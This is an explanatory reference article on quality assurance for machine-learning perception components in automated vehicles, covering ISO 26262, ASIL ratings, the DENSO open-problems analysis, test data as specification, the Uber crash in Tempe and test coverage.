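# Quality assurance for safety-critical machine learning: what a framework needs, and why none is yet standard

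## Quality assurance, and what changes when a component is learned from data

Quality assurance (QA) is the planned work that gives other people justified confidence that a product meets its requirements. In safety-critical engineering, where a failure can kill or badly injure someone, those people include regulators, courts and the public. Engineers have established methods for assuring the software in car brakes, railway signals and aircraft controls. These methods depend on the way people develop ordinary software, which is to decide what it should do, write that down as requirements, and then write code to match.

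A learned component has no such history. Its behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules an engineer wrote. Learned components do much of the perception work in an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that, while active, performs the whole driving task without a human driver. Manufacturers cannot replace them with hand-written rules, because nobody knows how to write rules that find pedestrians in camera images anywhere near as well. They therefore have to show that a learned component is good enough to use in a machine that can kill people, but engineers, standards bodies and regulators do not yet agree on the concepts for showing this.

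### How engineers assure conventional software

Car makers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning, explains that ISO 26262 is the automotive version of IEC 61508, an older and more general standard.

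Engineers start by listing hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, such as the brakes coming on at speed for no reason, and setting a safety goal for each. They derive safety requirements from the goals, an architecture of software components from the requirements, and a design for each unit from the architecture. Each unit's design specifies its inputs, outputs and error handling in enough detail for a programmer to code it. Engineers then test each unit against its design, the assembled units against the architecture, and the finished software against the safety requirements. In a diagram, the design steps descend and the tests ascend to form a V, so the scheme is called the V-model. According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), its purpose is to ensure that the architecture fulfils the safety requirements and that the tests exercise them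 sufficiently. Checking a product against its specification in this way is called verification, while validation is checking that the specified product is safe and fit for its real use. The V-model lets an assessor trace a piece of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

An Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, determines how rigorous the engineers' work must be at each step, from A (least strict) to D. To assign it, they rate every hazardous event on three scales. *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) sets these out in full. Severity runs from S1, light and moderate injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure runs from E1, a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year, to E4, one that comes up on almost every drive. Controllability runs from C1, where at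 least 99% of drivers or other road users could usually avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could. The standard combines the ratings in a lookup table, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives "QM", ordinary quality management with no special safety requirements.

An ADS that drives into a pedestrian on a city street scores S3 and E4. It also scores C3 because no driver is there to step in. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) gives the same reason for a C3 rating in one of its hazard analyses. The scores total 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. The level determines which methods the standard recommends. For software units, it recommends deliberately injecting faults at levels A to C and highly recommends it at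 D. It also highly recommends back-to-back comparison of a design model with the code at C and D. These methods cost money, and Khastgir and colleagues observe that the industry therefore leans towards lower ratings.

### A pedestrian detector, from data to vehicle

To build a component that finds pedestrians in camera images, developers begin with a model structure, in practice a neural network. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that turns the pixels of an image into a list of labelled boxes. These steps contain millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and with random parameters the boxes are meaningless. The developers collect images from the road and pay people to draw a box around every pedestrian. These labelled images are the training data. A training algorithm runs the network on some of the images, measures how far its boxes are from the human-drawn ones,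 and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After a great many repetitions, the developers freeze the parameters. The structure with its frozen parameters is the trained model.

A large network can memorise its training images, so good results on them are weak evidence that it will work on new ones. The developers therefore hold back some labelled images as test data. If these show 10,000 pedestrians and the detector finds 9,700, its detection rate, the share of real objects that a model detects, is 97%. The developers would report the number of false alarms next to it. (They usually keep a third portion, called validation data, for choosing between candidate models. This is unrelated to validation in the safety engineer's sense.) The 97% is an estimate, and it holds for images like the test images. If the developers recorded everything in a Californian summer,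 it is a poor guide to how the detector will perform in a Finnish January. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use.

The detector belongs to the vehicle's perception subsystem, which identifies what is around the car. A planning subsystem chooses a path and a speed, and a control subsystem turns these into steering and braking. Learned models can be used in perception and planning, while control can rely on conventional control theory. Some developers instead train an end-to-end driving model, a single learned model that maps sensor data to a driving path or controls without separately specified parts. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) concluded in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that such a model has no unit level at which to apply the V-model, and recommended that the standard not encourage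 the approach.

The detector can miss a person even when the processor runs correctly and the code does what its programmers intended. A different standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of risk. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as freedom from unreasonable risk when nothing is broken but the function is not good enough.

Salay and colleagues examined the software part of ISO 26262 to see how much of it still applies to a learned component. They counted 75 development techniques, 34 of them for individual units. About 40% of the unit-level techniques made no sense for a learned model, such as the rule against using one variable name for two purposes. Others needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together. The rest carried over unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. The count may understate the difficulty, because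 the more serious objection was to the V-model itself. The left side of the V assumes a full specification of each component's behaviour, and a training set cannot stand in for one because it is always incomplete.

### The diagnosis from DENSO

Three engineers at DENSO, a Japanese car-parts supplier, put the difficulty in more general terms. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance*, wrote that safety-critical machine learning had no widely accepted QA concepts or techniques, and that the open problems themselves lay unsorted across several fields. They sorted them into a grid, with three levels (the in-vehicle driving system, its subsystems, the model) against three steps of development (design, verification, operation). A year later Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, redrew the grid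 with two levels and with requirement, design and verification as the steps. In brief, it contains these problems:

| | Requirement | Design | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | No standard way to define the conditions in which the vehicle may drive; no quality model suited to learned parts | Retraining a model can force changes in the system around it | Road testing alone takes too many miles, and simulation must match real roads |
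| Learned model | Developers do not specify the test data in advance | No standard process for designing training data | Test data cannot measure robustness or interpretability |

The lower row yields the four things that, on their account, learned models lack: a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness.

Pedestrians may be old or young, and may carry bags or umbrellas, and Kuwajima and colleagues doubt that anyone can state unambiguously which of them the detector covers. In practice, developers gather the images they can get and split them into training and test sets, and the test set becomes the requirement by default. If the images include hardly any wheelchair users, the detector is effectively not required to find them. The DENSO proposal was to decide the make-up of the test data first, from the intended conditions of use, so that it serves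 as a requirements specification. Salay and colleagues relay a more pessimistic view from earlier work by Spanfelner and others, that people understand the category "pedestrian" partly through examples, so a complete specification may be impossible in principle. Partial specifications are still possible, such as a rule that pedestrians are under nine feet tall, which removes some false alarms but will not find anyone the detector has missed.

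Without a design specification, the detector is hard to review. A reviewer of hand-written code can look for the lines that handle people at night, but the detector has only parameters, none of which an engineer chose. Kuwajima and colleagues at DENSO regard this as unavoidable, because the performance comes from parameters too numerous to set by hand. Even for a small change, such as adding images of cyclists to correct a weakness, retraining can alter all the parameters, including those behind the good results on pedestrians. Kuwajima and colleagues call this "Change Anything Change Everything", a name borrowed from earlier work at Google. They advise developers to record the model structure, training data, training settings and random seeds so that someone else can repeat the training. That is sensible, but it does not give a reviewer a design to check. The lack of a design also makes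 redundancy hard to rely on, because two detectors with the same blind spots do not back each other up, and nobody can tell beforehand whether the blind spots coincide.

A lack of interpretability here means that an engineer can read every internal value of the network and still not know why it missed the man at the bus stop. One partial remedy is to cover parts of the image in turn and note where the answer changes, which produces a map of the regions that mattered. If the map highlights the kerb and not the man, the developers learn something about which images to collect next. This helps with debugging but is much less useful to an assessor, because each map covers only one image and the assessor wants to know about the images nobody has looked at.

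Robustness is the property that small or irrelevant changes of input do not change the output in a harmful way. Image models often lack it. Noise too slight for a person to notice can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence, and researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Ordinary test data does not include these variants, so engineers have to generate disturbances around each test image and find the largest one under which the detector still answers correctly. Kuwajima and colleagues also treat rare cases as part of robustness, which goes beyond the usual meaning of the word. A pedestrian in a carnival costume is not a small change to a familiar image, and showing that the detector can handle him requires different evidence.

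The DENSO engineers then asked how the four lacks affect existing quality measurement. SQuaRE, an international family of software quality standards, builds its measures from countable elements, such as the number of failures that occurred. The engineers checked 366 elements against the four lacks, 1,464 combinations in all, and found problems with 20. These problems affect the measures of whether the software does its job. For example, SQuaRE scores functional correctness as 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B the number of functions considered. For the detector, B has no definite value, because nobody can say how many functions "detect pedestrians" comprises, and A is unstable, because a slight change of input can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Missing requirements and missing robustness account for 15 of the 20 problem combinations. The engineers found no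 affected elements in areas such as security and performance efficiency, which make up much of the standard.

That was the problem as described in 2018 and 2019, and later work attributes somewhat less of it to machine learning. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) disputes the safety researcher Philip Koopman's slogan "Machine Learning breaks the Vee" and argues that much of the difficulty comes from the open world. In its example, a vehicle passes a row of parked cars too fast to stop for a pedestrian who is hidden between two of them and about to step out. Nobody specified that the vehicle must allow for hidden areas, so a system made entirely of hand-written rules would hit the pedestrian too. In a learned system, the same omission appears as training data without labelled hidden areas. The argument seems right, and the DENSO engineers had partly conceded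 it in their 2019 paper, which describes the open environment as not directly related to machine learning. If so, much of the missing requirements specification is a problem of driving in public, and work on describing road conditions will help with every kind of system. Opacity and fragility under small changes are more specific to machine learning.

The list of shortcomings is not settled either. Pavlitska and colleagues consider five limitations of neural networks in perception: generalization, efficiency, explainability, plausibility (some models detect pedestrians floating in mid-air) and robustness. They note that the field has no common taxonomy and that existing standards do not fully cover the five. Robustness and explainability match two of DENSO's four shortcomings. Missing specifications, which DENSO includes, are not on Pavlitska and colleagues' 2026 list because it covers only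 properties of the network.

### What a complete framework would contain

Several strands of work suggest what would have to be in place before anyone could call the problem solved. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) names data quality assessments, robustness evaluations and performance figures under diverse conditions as new types of evidence that learned components call for. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument through each stage of the learning process, and stresses that such arguments mean something only in the context of the whole system and its use. Put together with the DENSO diagnosis, these give eight parts, here with the detector as the example:

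- stated requirements: which people the detector must find, in what conditions and how reliably;
- adequate data: grounds for thinking that the training and test images represent those people and conditions;
- a stopping rule for testing, so that developers stop because they have tested enough and not because the launch date has come;
- evidence of robustness to rain on the lens, odd lighting and deliberate interference;
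- protection in operation, for instance a runtime monitor, which watches a component in use and triggers a safe response when its output cannot be relied on;
- an acceptance threshold, meaning an agreed level of remaining risk below which the vehicle may go on the road;
- an argument that joins all this into a case that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use;
- rules for change, which settle how much of the evidence the developers must produce again after retraining.

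It is hard to tell from a model's detection rate whether a vehicle meets a risk threshold, because the harm from a missed detection depends partly on distance. Missing a pedestrian at 90 metres may do no harm if the model detects them at 70, but a miss at 15 metres can be fatal. Nolte and colleagues report that the link between performance figures for models and safety figures for vehicles still needs research, and that ISO/PAS 8800, a recent specification for AI in road vehicles, requires traceability between the two levels without giving a method for it.

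### Four questions for calling a concept accepted

Proposals exist for every one of the eight parts, so the useful test is whether a given concept has become an accepted measure. The following four questions are this reference's own yardstick and come from no standard:

1. Do two assessors get the same value?
2. Does the value predict harm?
3. Is there an agreed threshold?
4. Do standards bodies and authorities use it?

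A partial precedent is the framework for measuring the safety of automated vehicles that RAND, an American policy research institute, published in 2018. RAND found no consensus definition of safety and no accepted industry-wide way of demonstrating it. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Report Offers Framework for Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), its criteria for a measure were that it be valid, feasible, reliable and non-manipulatable. Reliability corresponds to the question about two assessors. Validity, which RAND explains as a measure's ability to distinguish safe from unsafe, corresponds to the question about harm. Manipulation also bears on harm, because a number that a developer can raise without making the vehicle safer no longer predicts harm. RAND chose to measure whole vehicles partly because the quality of a camera lens may indicate how well a system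 sees but not how that affects safety. The same doubt applies to any figure for a detector on its own.

The questions about thresholds and official use are there because QA has to persuade outsiders. Kuwajima and colleagues argued in 2019 that if each company follows its own concepts, a third party has to evaluate every case separately, and the company must then either risk being misunderstood or disclose proprietary details.

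It would be unfair to hold learned components to a standard that conventional practice fails, so we should ask the same questions about the ASIL. Khastgir and colleagues gathered twelve practitioners, eight of them functional safety specialists who had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. Working in three groups, the practitioners rated the same two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h: hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking without cause. In the first round, all three groups gave different levels for both events. After some members switched groups, two groups rated the collision ASIL C and the third rated it QM, three levels lower. The researchers then handed out written rules for severity and controllability. The groups disagreed again in the next round. In the last round, they agreed on ASIL A for the braking event but remained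 up to two levels apart on the collision. This was one small workshop on a kind of vehicle the standard was not designed for, but the participants rate hazards professionally.

The ASIL does poorly on agreement between assessors. It is hard to score on harm, because it sets the rigour of development and does not forecast injuries. It does well on the other two questions, because a fixed table turns ratings into levels and an international standard is built around it. The ASIL's acceptance, even though assessors still disagree about which level to assign, suggests that a measure for learned components need not be perfect on all four counts to be useful. But it does need an agreed threshold and an institution that applies it.

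## Stating what a learned component must do

Before developers can show that a pedestrian detector is good enough, they need a written statement of what it must do. Accuracy, safety and quality are different requirements, though people discussing learned components often use the words interchangeably. Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that match the labels. If one image in a hundred contains a pedestrian, a model that never detects one is 99% accurate. Safety is a property of the whole vehicle in its surroundings, so a shuttle moving at walking pace with a mediocre detector may be safer than a fast car with an excellent one. Quality, the broadest of the three, is how well a product meets people's needs, which include speed, security and ease of repair as well as safety.

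### Quality models and where they disagree

A quality model is an agreed list of the characteristics that make up quality. Engineers use it to check that they have written a requirement for each characteristic. SQuaRE, the family of standards that the DENSO engineers checked element by element, arranges its lists as trees. For example, reliability divides into sub-characteristics such as maturity, and maturity has measures such as the mean time between failures.

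The version that Kuwajima and colleagues examined gave a software product eight characteristics, from functional suitability to portability, but safety was not among them. A similar characteristic, "freedom from risk", appeared in a separate model for the product in use. They found that machine learning affected none of the 21 elements in that branch. This is less reassuring if those elements mostly count harm after it has happened, as seems likely.

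The 2023 revision of ISO/IEC 25010, which contains the product model, made safety a separate characteristic. arc42, a reference site for software architects, gives the definition as the degree to which a product, in a specified context of use, avoids harming people, property, businesses, software or the environment. Under this definition, a detector's safety is undefined until someone specifies the vehicle that will use it and the roads where that vehicle will drive.

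ISO/IEC 25059, also from 2023, adapts the tree to AI systems. The European edition, ISO's *Software engineering* (2024), has new entries for robustness, transparency, user controllability, functional adaptability (learning from data or earlier results) and intervenability (whether an operator can step in to prevent harm). The standard cautions that machine learning often fails to give correct results in all circumstances, so developers should measure incorrect results as carefully as correct ones. The draft second edition, ISO's *Software engineering* (2025), adds environmental sustainability and a model for AI services. National bodies had until 12 March 2026 to vote on the draft.

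Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) starts from goals in its voluntary guideline. According to OECD's *ML Quality Management Guideline* (2025), an entry in a database of national AI initiatives, the guideline sets goals for safety, performance and fairness and manages them through eight criteria. The latest edition is the fourth, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023). The newest English edition is the third, from January 2023, and AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* page lists an English fourth edition as forthcoming.

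The lists disagree about more than wording:

- Safety is one of AIST's three goals. In ISO's product model it is one characteristic among nine, with no priority over compatibility or maintainability.
- Fairness is also a top-level goal for AIST, while ISO/IEC 25059 has no clause for it. The nearest heading is "societal and ethical risk mitigation".
- Transparency, in ISO's draft, is the degree to which appropriate information about a system reaches the people concerned. The DENSO engineers use the word for being able to understand why a network gave its answer. A developer could meet ISO's definition with excellent documentation of a network that nobody understands.
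- Robustness is only a branch of reliability for ISO, while for DENSO it is one of the four lacks and extends to rare cases.

These differences matter to a company that has to satisfy several customers or authorities, but merging the lists would not solve the main difficulty. ISO describes its model as a source of consistent terminology and a checklist for completeness, neither of which sets a threshold. Two assessors could agree that a developer has addressed every heading and still disagree about whether the detector is fit for the road. Quality models therefore do well on official use but poorly on the other three questions for an accepted measure.

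### Why "detect pedestrians" resists specification

The DENSO engineers say the requirements are missing because developers have not specified the conditions in which the model must work and cannot specify exactly what it should output for every image.

The car industry specifies the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the roads, weather, speeds and times in which an ADS is designed to drive. Kuwajima and colleagues compared it in 2018 to the scope of a warranty. An ODD for a robotaxi might cover the mapped streets of one district at up to 70 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather or light rain. Each clause sets a requirement. If the ODD includes nights, the developer has to show that the detector works at night. If it excludes snow, the detector doesn't have to detect people in snow, but the vehicle must notice when snow starts and safely stop driving.

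In 2019, as the DENSO engineers noted, there was no standard way to define an ODD. That has changed somewhat. ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a taxonomy of conditions, and ASAM, an automotive standards association, runs a project called OpenODD for describing them in a machine-readable form. Engineers can use a shared vocabulary to compare two ODDs, but not to show that the conditions chosen for Phoenix or Helsinki are the ones that matter there.

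The output is harder to specify. A programmer asked to write "detect pedestrians" in code would need to know whether to count someone on a skateboard, someone climbing out of a taxi, or a life-size poster at a bus shelter. They would also need to know how much of a person must be visible behind a parked van, how closely the bounding box must fit, and whether the detector may lose someone for one frame in ten. Some of these questions have reasonable answers, but the list has no natural end. Researchers have proposed two main substitutes for a complete specification, one based on examples and the other on human eyesight.

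### Test data as the specification

Under the DENSO proposal, developers set a share of the test data and a required performance for each driving condition. The proposal's example combines weather and time of day into four conditions. The last column below is for an invented model, added here to show how the requirements work.

| Condition | Share of test data | Required detection rate | Invented model |
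|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 90% | 95% |
| Fine night | 30% | 85% | 95% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 85% | 65% |
| Average | | 88% | 92% |

Days make up 60% of the data and nights 40%, so if pedestrians are spread across the cells in the same proportions, the required average is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 85% = 88%. The model averages 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92%. This is four points above the required average, but the model still fails because it misses 35 of every 100 pedestrians on rainy nights, and the requirement allows only 15. If only 2% of pedestrians were out on rainy nights, the same model would average 94.4%, although the danger to each of those pedestrians would be the same.

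The choice of cells can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a supplier proposes to drop weather and keep only day and night. The night cell now combines fine and rainy nights, and the model scores (30 × 95% + 10 × 65%) / 40 = 87.5%. The requirement for nights is 85%, so the same model now passes on the same images.

Kuwajima and colleagues have the developer or supplier of the model draw the lines at the start of the work, with the customer's agreement. Car makers buy most parts this way, and the vehicle maker does know the ODD. But both companies benefit if the model passes, and the people who walk on rainy nights are not a party to the contract. The numbers in the example also involve judgment. The DENSO engineers set a lower rate for pedestrians at night and a higher one for vehicles because they reasoned that vehicles are more common then. One could as easily argue the opposite, since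 the car's occupants are less likely to see a pedestrian in the dark, so she depends more on its sensors. The figures are only illustrative, but any real table would require the same choice, and a regulator or independent assessor seems better placed to approve it than the two companies alone.

A missing attribute is worse than a merged cell because it doesn't show in the table. The 95% on fine nights could come from a detector that finds only 40% of pedestrians pushing a bicycle and 96% of the rest, if those with bicycles make up 2% of the total (0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 96% ≈ 95%). The cell would pass by ten percentage points even though the detector missed 60% of people pushing bicycles. To find the problem, someone has to think of bicycles and label them in the data.

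Developers also cannot add every conceivable attribute. Ten attributes with three values each give 59,049 cells, and selecting among such combinations is a problem of test coverage. Even with only four cells, some may contain too few examples. A test set of 1,000 pedestrians with the proportions above contains 100 from rainy nights, and a measured rate of 85% on 100 people has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Developers therefore need more rainy-night images than ordinary driving would yield. They can weight the results to restore the true proportions when computing an average.

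The original DENSO table also has no category for pedestrians the model fails to detect, which matters for real detectors. It classifies each pedestrian as either "pedestrian" or "vehicle", and the two percentages add up to 100. The table above includes missed pedestrians by treating the figures as detection rates, but it no longer distinguishes a person the model misses from one it mislabels. A usable requirement would state separate rates for these two errors.

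Kuwajima and colleagues accept that examples alone are not enough. They suggest that engineers write the requirements in as much detail as they can, as a branching argument, and supply sample data for whatever remains vague. "Pedestrians" might branch into adults, children, wheelchair users and people with bicycles, each of which might branch again. They propose scoring the resulting tree by the share of its end points that have matching data. Two assessors given the same tree would probably agree on the score, but they might well draw different trees. A developer can also raise the score by deleting branches for which it has no images.

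The next step after a model fails a cell is also less clear than the V-model suggests. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, to a model that estimates a battery's charge. It explains that developers may have to revise the requirements for an AI system when it cannot meet them, for example because suitable data are hard to find. The surrounding system then has to compensate, through narrower operating conditions or a second kind of sensor. For the failed detector, the maker could keep the cars off the road on rainy nights or add radar. Either is legitimate engineering, but lowering the requirement from 85% to 65% and changing nothing else is not. An assessor can tell the difference only if the developer records the original requirement and the reason for changing it.

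### Requirements from human performance

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change to an image does not affect a person's answer, it should not affect the model's either. This avoids having to describe pedestrians or cars. A little frost on the lens should make no difference, for example, but a solid sheet of ice may. The main task is to find how much an image can change before people's answers change.

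They first needed a scale for how much an image has changed. Simple pixel differences correspond poorly to what people see, so they built on two established measures of image quality. Their measure, Δv, is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, so a Δv near 1 means that almost none survives.

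Hu and colleagues chose the changes using CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of what can go wrong in computer vision. In a HAZOP ("hazard and operability study"), analysts apply guide words such as "more", "less" or "none" to each property of each part of a process. For example, "more" brightness from a light source can mean glare. The catalogue covers light sources, the air or other medium, objects, the observer (the camera) and the algorithm. Hu and colleagues kept 954 of its 1,470 entries, dropping those that a change to a single image cannot represent, including everything that involves time. They narrowed 50 image transformations from two software collections to eight, including frost, blur, noise and changes of brightness.

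About 2,000 people then judged the images through an online work platform. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and had to choose between "car" and "not car". Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The researchers sorted the images by Δv and looked for the point at which human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the unaltered images. That point was 0.48 for random shifts of colour, 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for blur. People could therefore still pick out cars in blurred images that had lost nearly all their detail.

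The requirement is therefore that frost must not lower the model's accuracy up to a Δv of 0.84. A second version of the requirement compares the model's answers before and after the change, so it can be used on images without labels. As an example, the researchers tested ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on images with added noise. Its estimated accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, and at 95% confidence the fall could be as large as about 1.5 points. ResNet50 failed because the test requires confidence that accuracy does not fall.

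This is partial progress towards an accepted measure, because two assessors with the same human data and enough test images should reach nearly the same result, and the threshold comes from an experiment instead of a negotiation. The data are also quick to gather. The researchers estimate about 1,000 seconds of viewing time per transformation, compared with 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set.

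The requirement is relative, however. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model satisfies it by getting one image in three right both before and after the change. Someone still has to set the required performance on unaltered images, so the method cannot replace the DENSO table. The requirement also compares averages over the whole tolerated range, so good results on light frost can offset bad ones on heavy frost.

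The thresholds do not transfer between kinds of image either. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The published experiments concern cars, so a car maker would need new ones for pedestrians and for its own cameras. Human performance is a sensible minimum in daylight but may be too low a standard in the dark, because people are bad at seeing dark-clothed pedestrians at night and a car with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can do much better.

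### When the data are good enough

Both answers use data to specify much of what would otherwise be written in words. If the test images are the specification, an error in them is an error in the requirements. Skoglund and colleagues ask that training data be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Few engineers would object to these criteria, but they disagree about how representative the data must be to count as sufficient.

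Data can be representative only of something specific, which for a vehicle is its operational design domain (ODD). A developer who has stated the expected mix of conditions can compare the collected images with it. Otherwise, they can show only that the training and test sets resemble each other.

The labels need checking too. If the people who draw the boxes overlook a pedestrian in a dark doorway, she isn't counted, so the model's measured detection rate does not fall when it misses her as well. Such mistakes are hard to catch because people and models may find the same images difficult. Kuwajima and colleagues note that the label may be at fault when a model's answer counts as wrong although the model was attending to a sensible part of the image. Collecting several independent labels per image also helps, but the cost grows with the number of images.

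The DENSO engineers concede that nobody can know whether a collection of rare cases is complete. They propose measuring the search by the effort spent and the number of new rare cases found per unit of time. A falling discovery rate is encouraging if the search stays equally thorough, but the rate would also fall if the test drivers kept to the same quiet roads. The CV-HAZOP catalogue of risks offers a partial check that does not depend on the developer's own experience. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest that a test set should include every risk in the catalogue and give some risks more weight than others. The catalogue covers how light reaches a camera and how the software interprets it. It mostly excludes people behaving unexpectedly, so those cases have to come from catalogues of driving scenarios.

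An adequate test set can also become misleading through distribution shift, even if the model stays the same. For example, electric scooters appear, fashions change, or a city repaints its crossings. A written statement of the assumed conditions at least gives the operator something to compare new data with.

Standards bodies have begun to turn these concerns into procedures. In 2019, DENSO engineers complained that SQuaRE's data model covered data inside a finished system, such as customers' addresses, but not the data used to build one. The ISO/IEC 5259 series fills that gap. According to ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), its parts cover terminology, quality characteristics, management requirements, processes and governance. The series applies to machine learning of every kind, so it cannot specify how many wheelchair users a pedestrian data set needs. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues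 (2025), engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, deal specifically with driving in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*. They follow ISO/PAS 8800 and treat a shortcoming in a data set as a possible cause of hazards. They derive safety requirements for the data and apply them from collection and labelling through to maintenance.

Vehicle regulators are at an earlier stage. WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle regulations, has a working party on automated vehicles called GRVA. In September 2025, GRVA received *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) from WMG, a department of the University of Warwick. The meeting's agenda, GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025), lists the proposal under an item for exchanging views. The same item notes that in June WP.29 approved terms of reference for an informal working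 group on AI. The proposal is a sign that regulators may come to examine data sets directly, but it is only guidance for discussion and does not bind manufacturers. Shared terms and procedures for data adequacy now exist, but there is still no agreed threshold for a pedestrian detector.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental ADS built by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

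The sensors worked, and radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph (70 km/h). Emergency braking from that speed takes roughly 30 metres. Over the next few seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

The labels mattered because the software used them to predict where things would go. It expected a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It assigned crossing the road as a possible goal only to pedestrians near a crosswalk; the designers had made no provision for jaywalkers. If the software had kept one label for the woman, it could still have projected her path from her observed movement. But each time the label changed,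 it stopped using her earlier track to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object, either stationary or moving along a lane, while she walked steadily across the road.

The software detected the impending collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any hard reaction, because false alarms had been causing needless braking. It relied on the operator to act in the meantime, but she was looking at her phone. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, too late to make a difference.

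The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. A better specification alone might not have saved Herzberg. Still, the case is hard for every method described above. The crash happened on a dry night, on a route that Uber had mapped and chosen for testing, so an ODD written in terms of roads and weather would have included it. In the DENSO table it falls under "fine night", the same category as pedestrians whom the detector handled well. Comparing the system with human performance on single images would have exposed some of the confusion over labels, but not the loss of her track, which only appears over time.

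People designed the assumption about crosswalks into the prediction software, so it did not come from training data either. This supports the argument by Nolte and colleagues that the open world causes much of the trouble, with or without machine learning. Test images of people wheeling bicycles at night could have revealed the unstable labels. But to find the missing goal, someone at Uber would have had to write down that people also cross roads away from crosswalks, and require the prediction software to expect it.

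## Test coverage

Even if developers identify every condition that matters, including pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, these conditions combine in far more ways than anyone can test, so developers have to decide when to stop. They measure coverage by listing the items they could test, such as lines of code, parts of a neural network or driving situations, and counting how many the tests reach. The result depends on which kind of item they list.

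### Coverage of ordinary code

A few lines of code might brake a car if an obstacle is ahead and less than 20 metres away, or if the driver presses the brake pedal. Statement coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. One test with the pedal pressed runs them all, but it would also pass if the car braked constantly. Branch coverage requires the tests to make each decision come out both true and false, so the developer adds a test with a clear road and the pedal released. Neither test involves an obstacle, so both would still pass if the developer had typed 2 metres instead of 20.

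Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap. For each condition in a decision, it requires two tests showing that the condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Obstacle ahead | Under 20 metres | Pedal pressed | Car should brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
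| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Comparing tests 1 and 2 isolates the effect of the obstacle, comparing tests 1 and 3 isolates the effect of the distance, and comparing tests 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the pedal. Test 1 also exposes the mistyped number if it puts the obstacle at 10 metres. Testing every combination would take eight tests instead of four, and the difference grows quickly with the number of conditions.

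ISO 26262 highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at ASIL D, its strictest level. DO-178C, the equivalent guidance for aircraft software, requires it where a failure could be catastrophic. Developers can therefore stop adding tests once they have tested every coverage item or justified leaving it out.

Meeting the coverage rule is weaker evidence of thorough testing than the rule's official standing suggests. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection among suites of the same size. Code coverage also cannot reveal missing code, such as the crossing goal absent from Uber's software. It is still useful because each branch marks a distinction that a programmer thought important,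 so an unreached branch points to a specific situation that nobody has tested.

### Why the rule fails for a neural network

A neural network contains hardly any such branches. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters and adds up the results. In a common design, it then outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The program repeats the same few lines of code for every neuron, so processing one photograph of an empty street can run nearly all the code.

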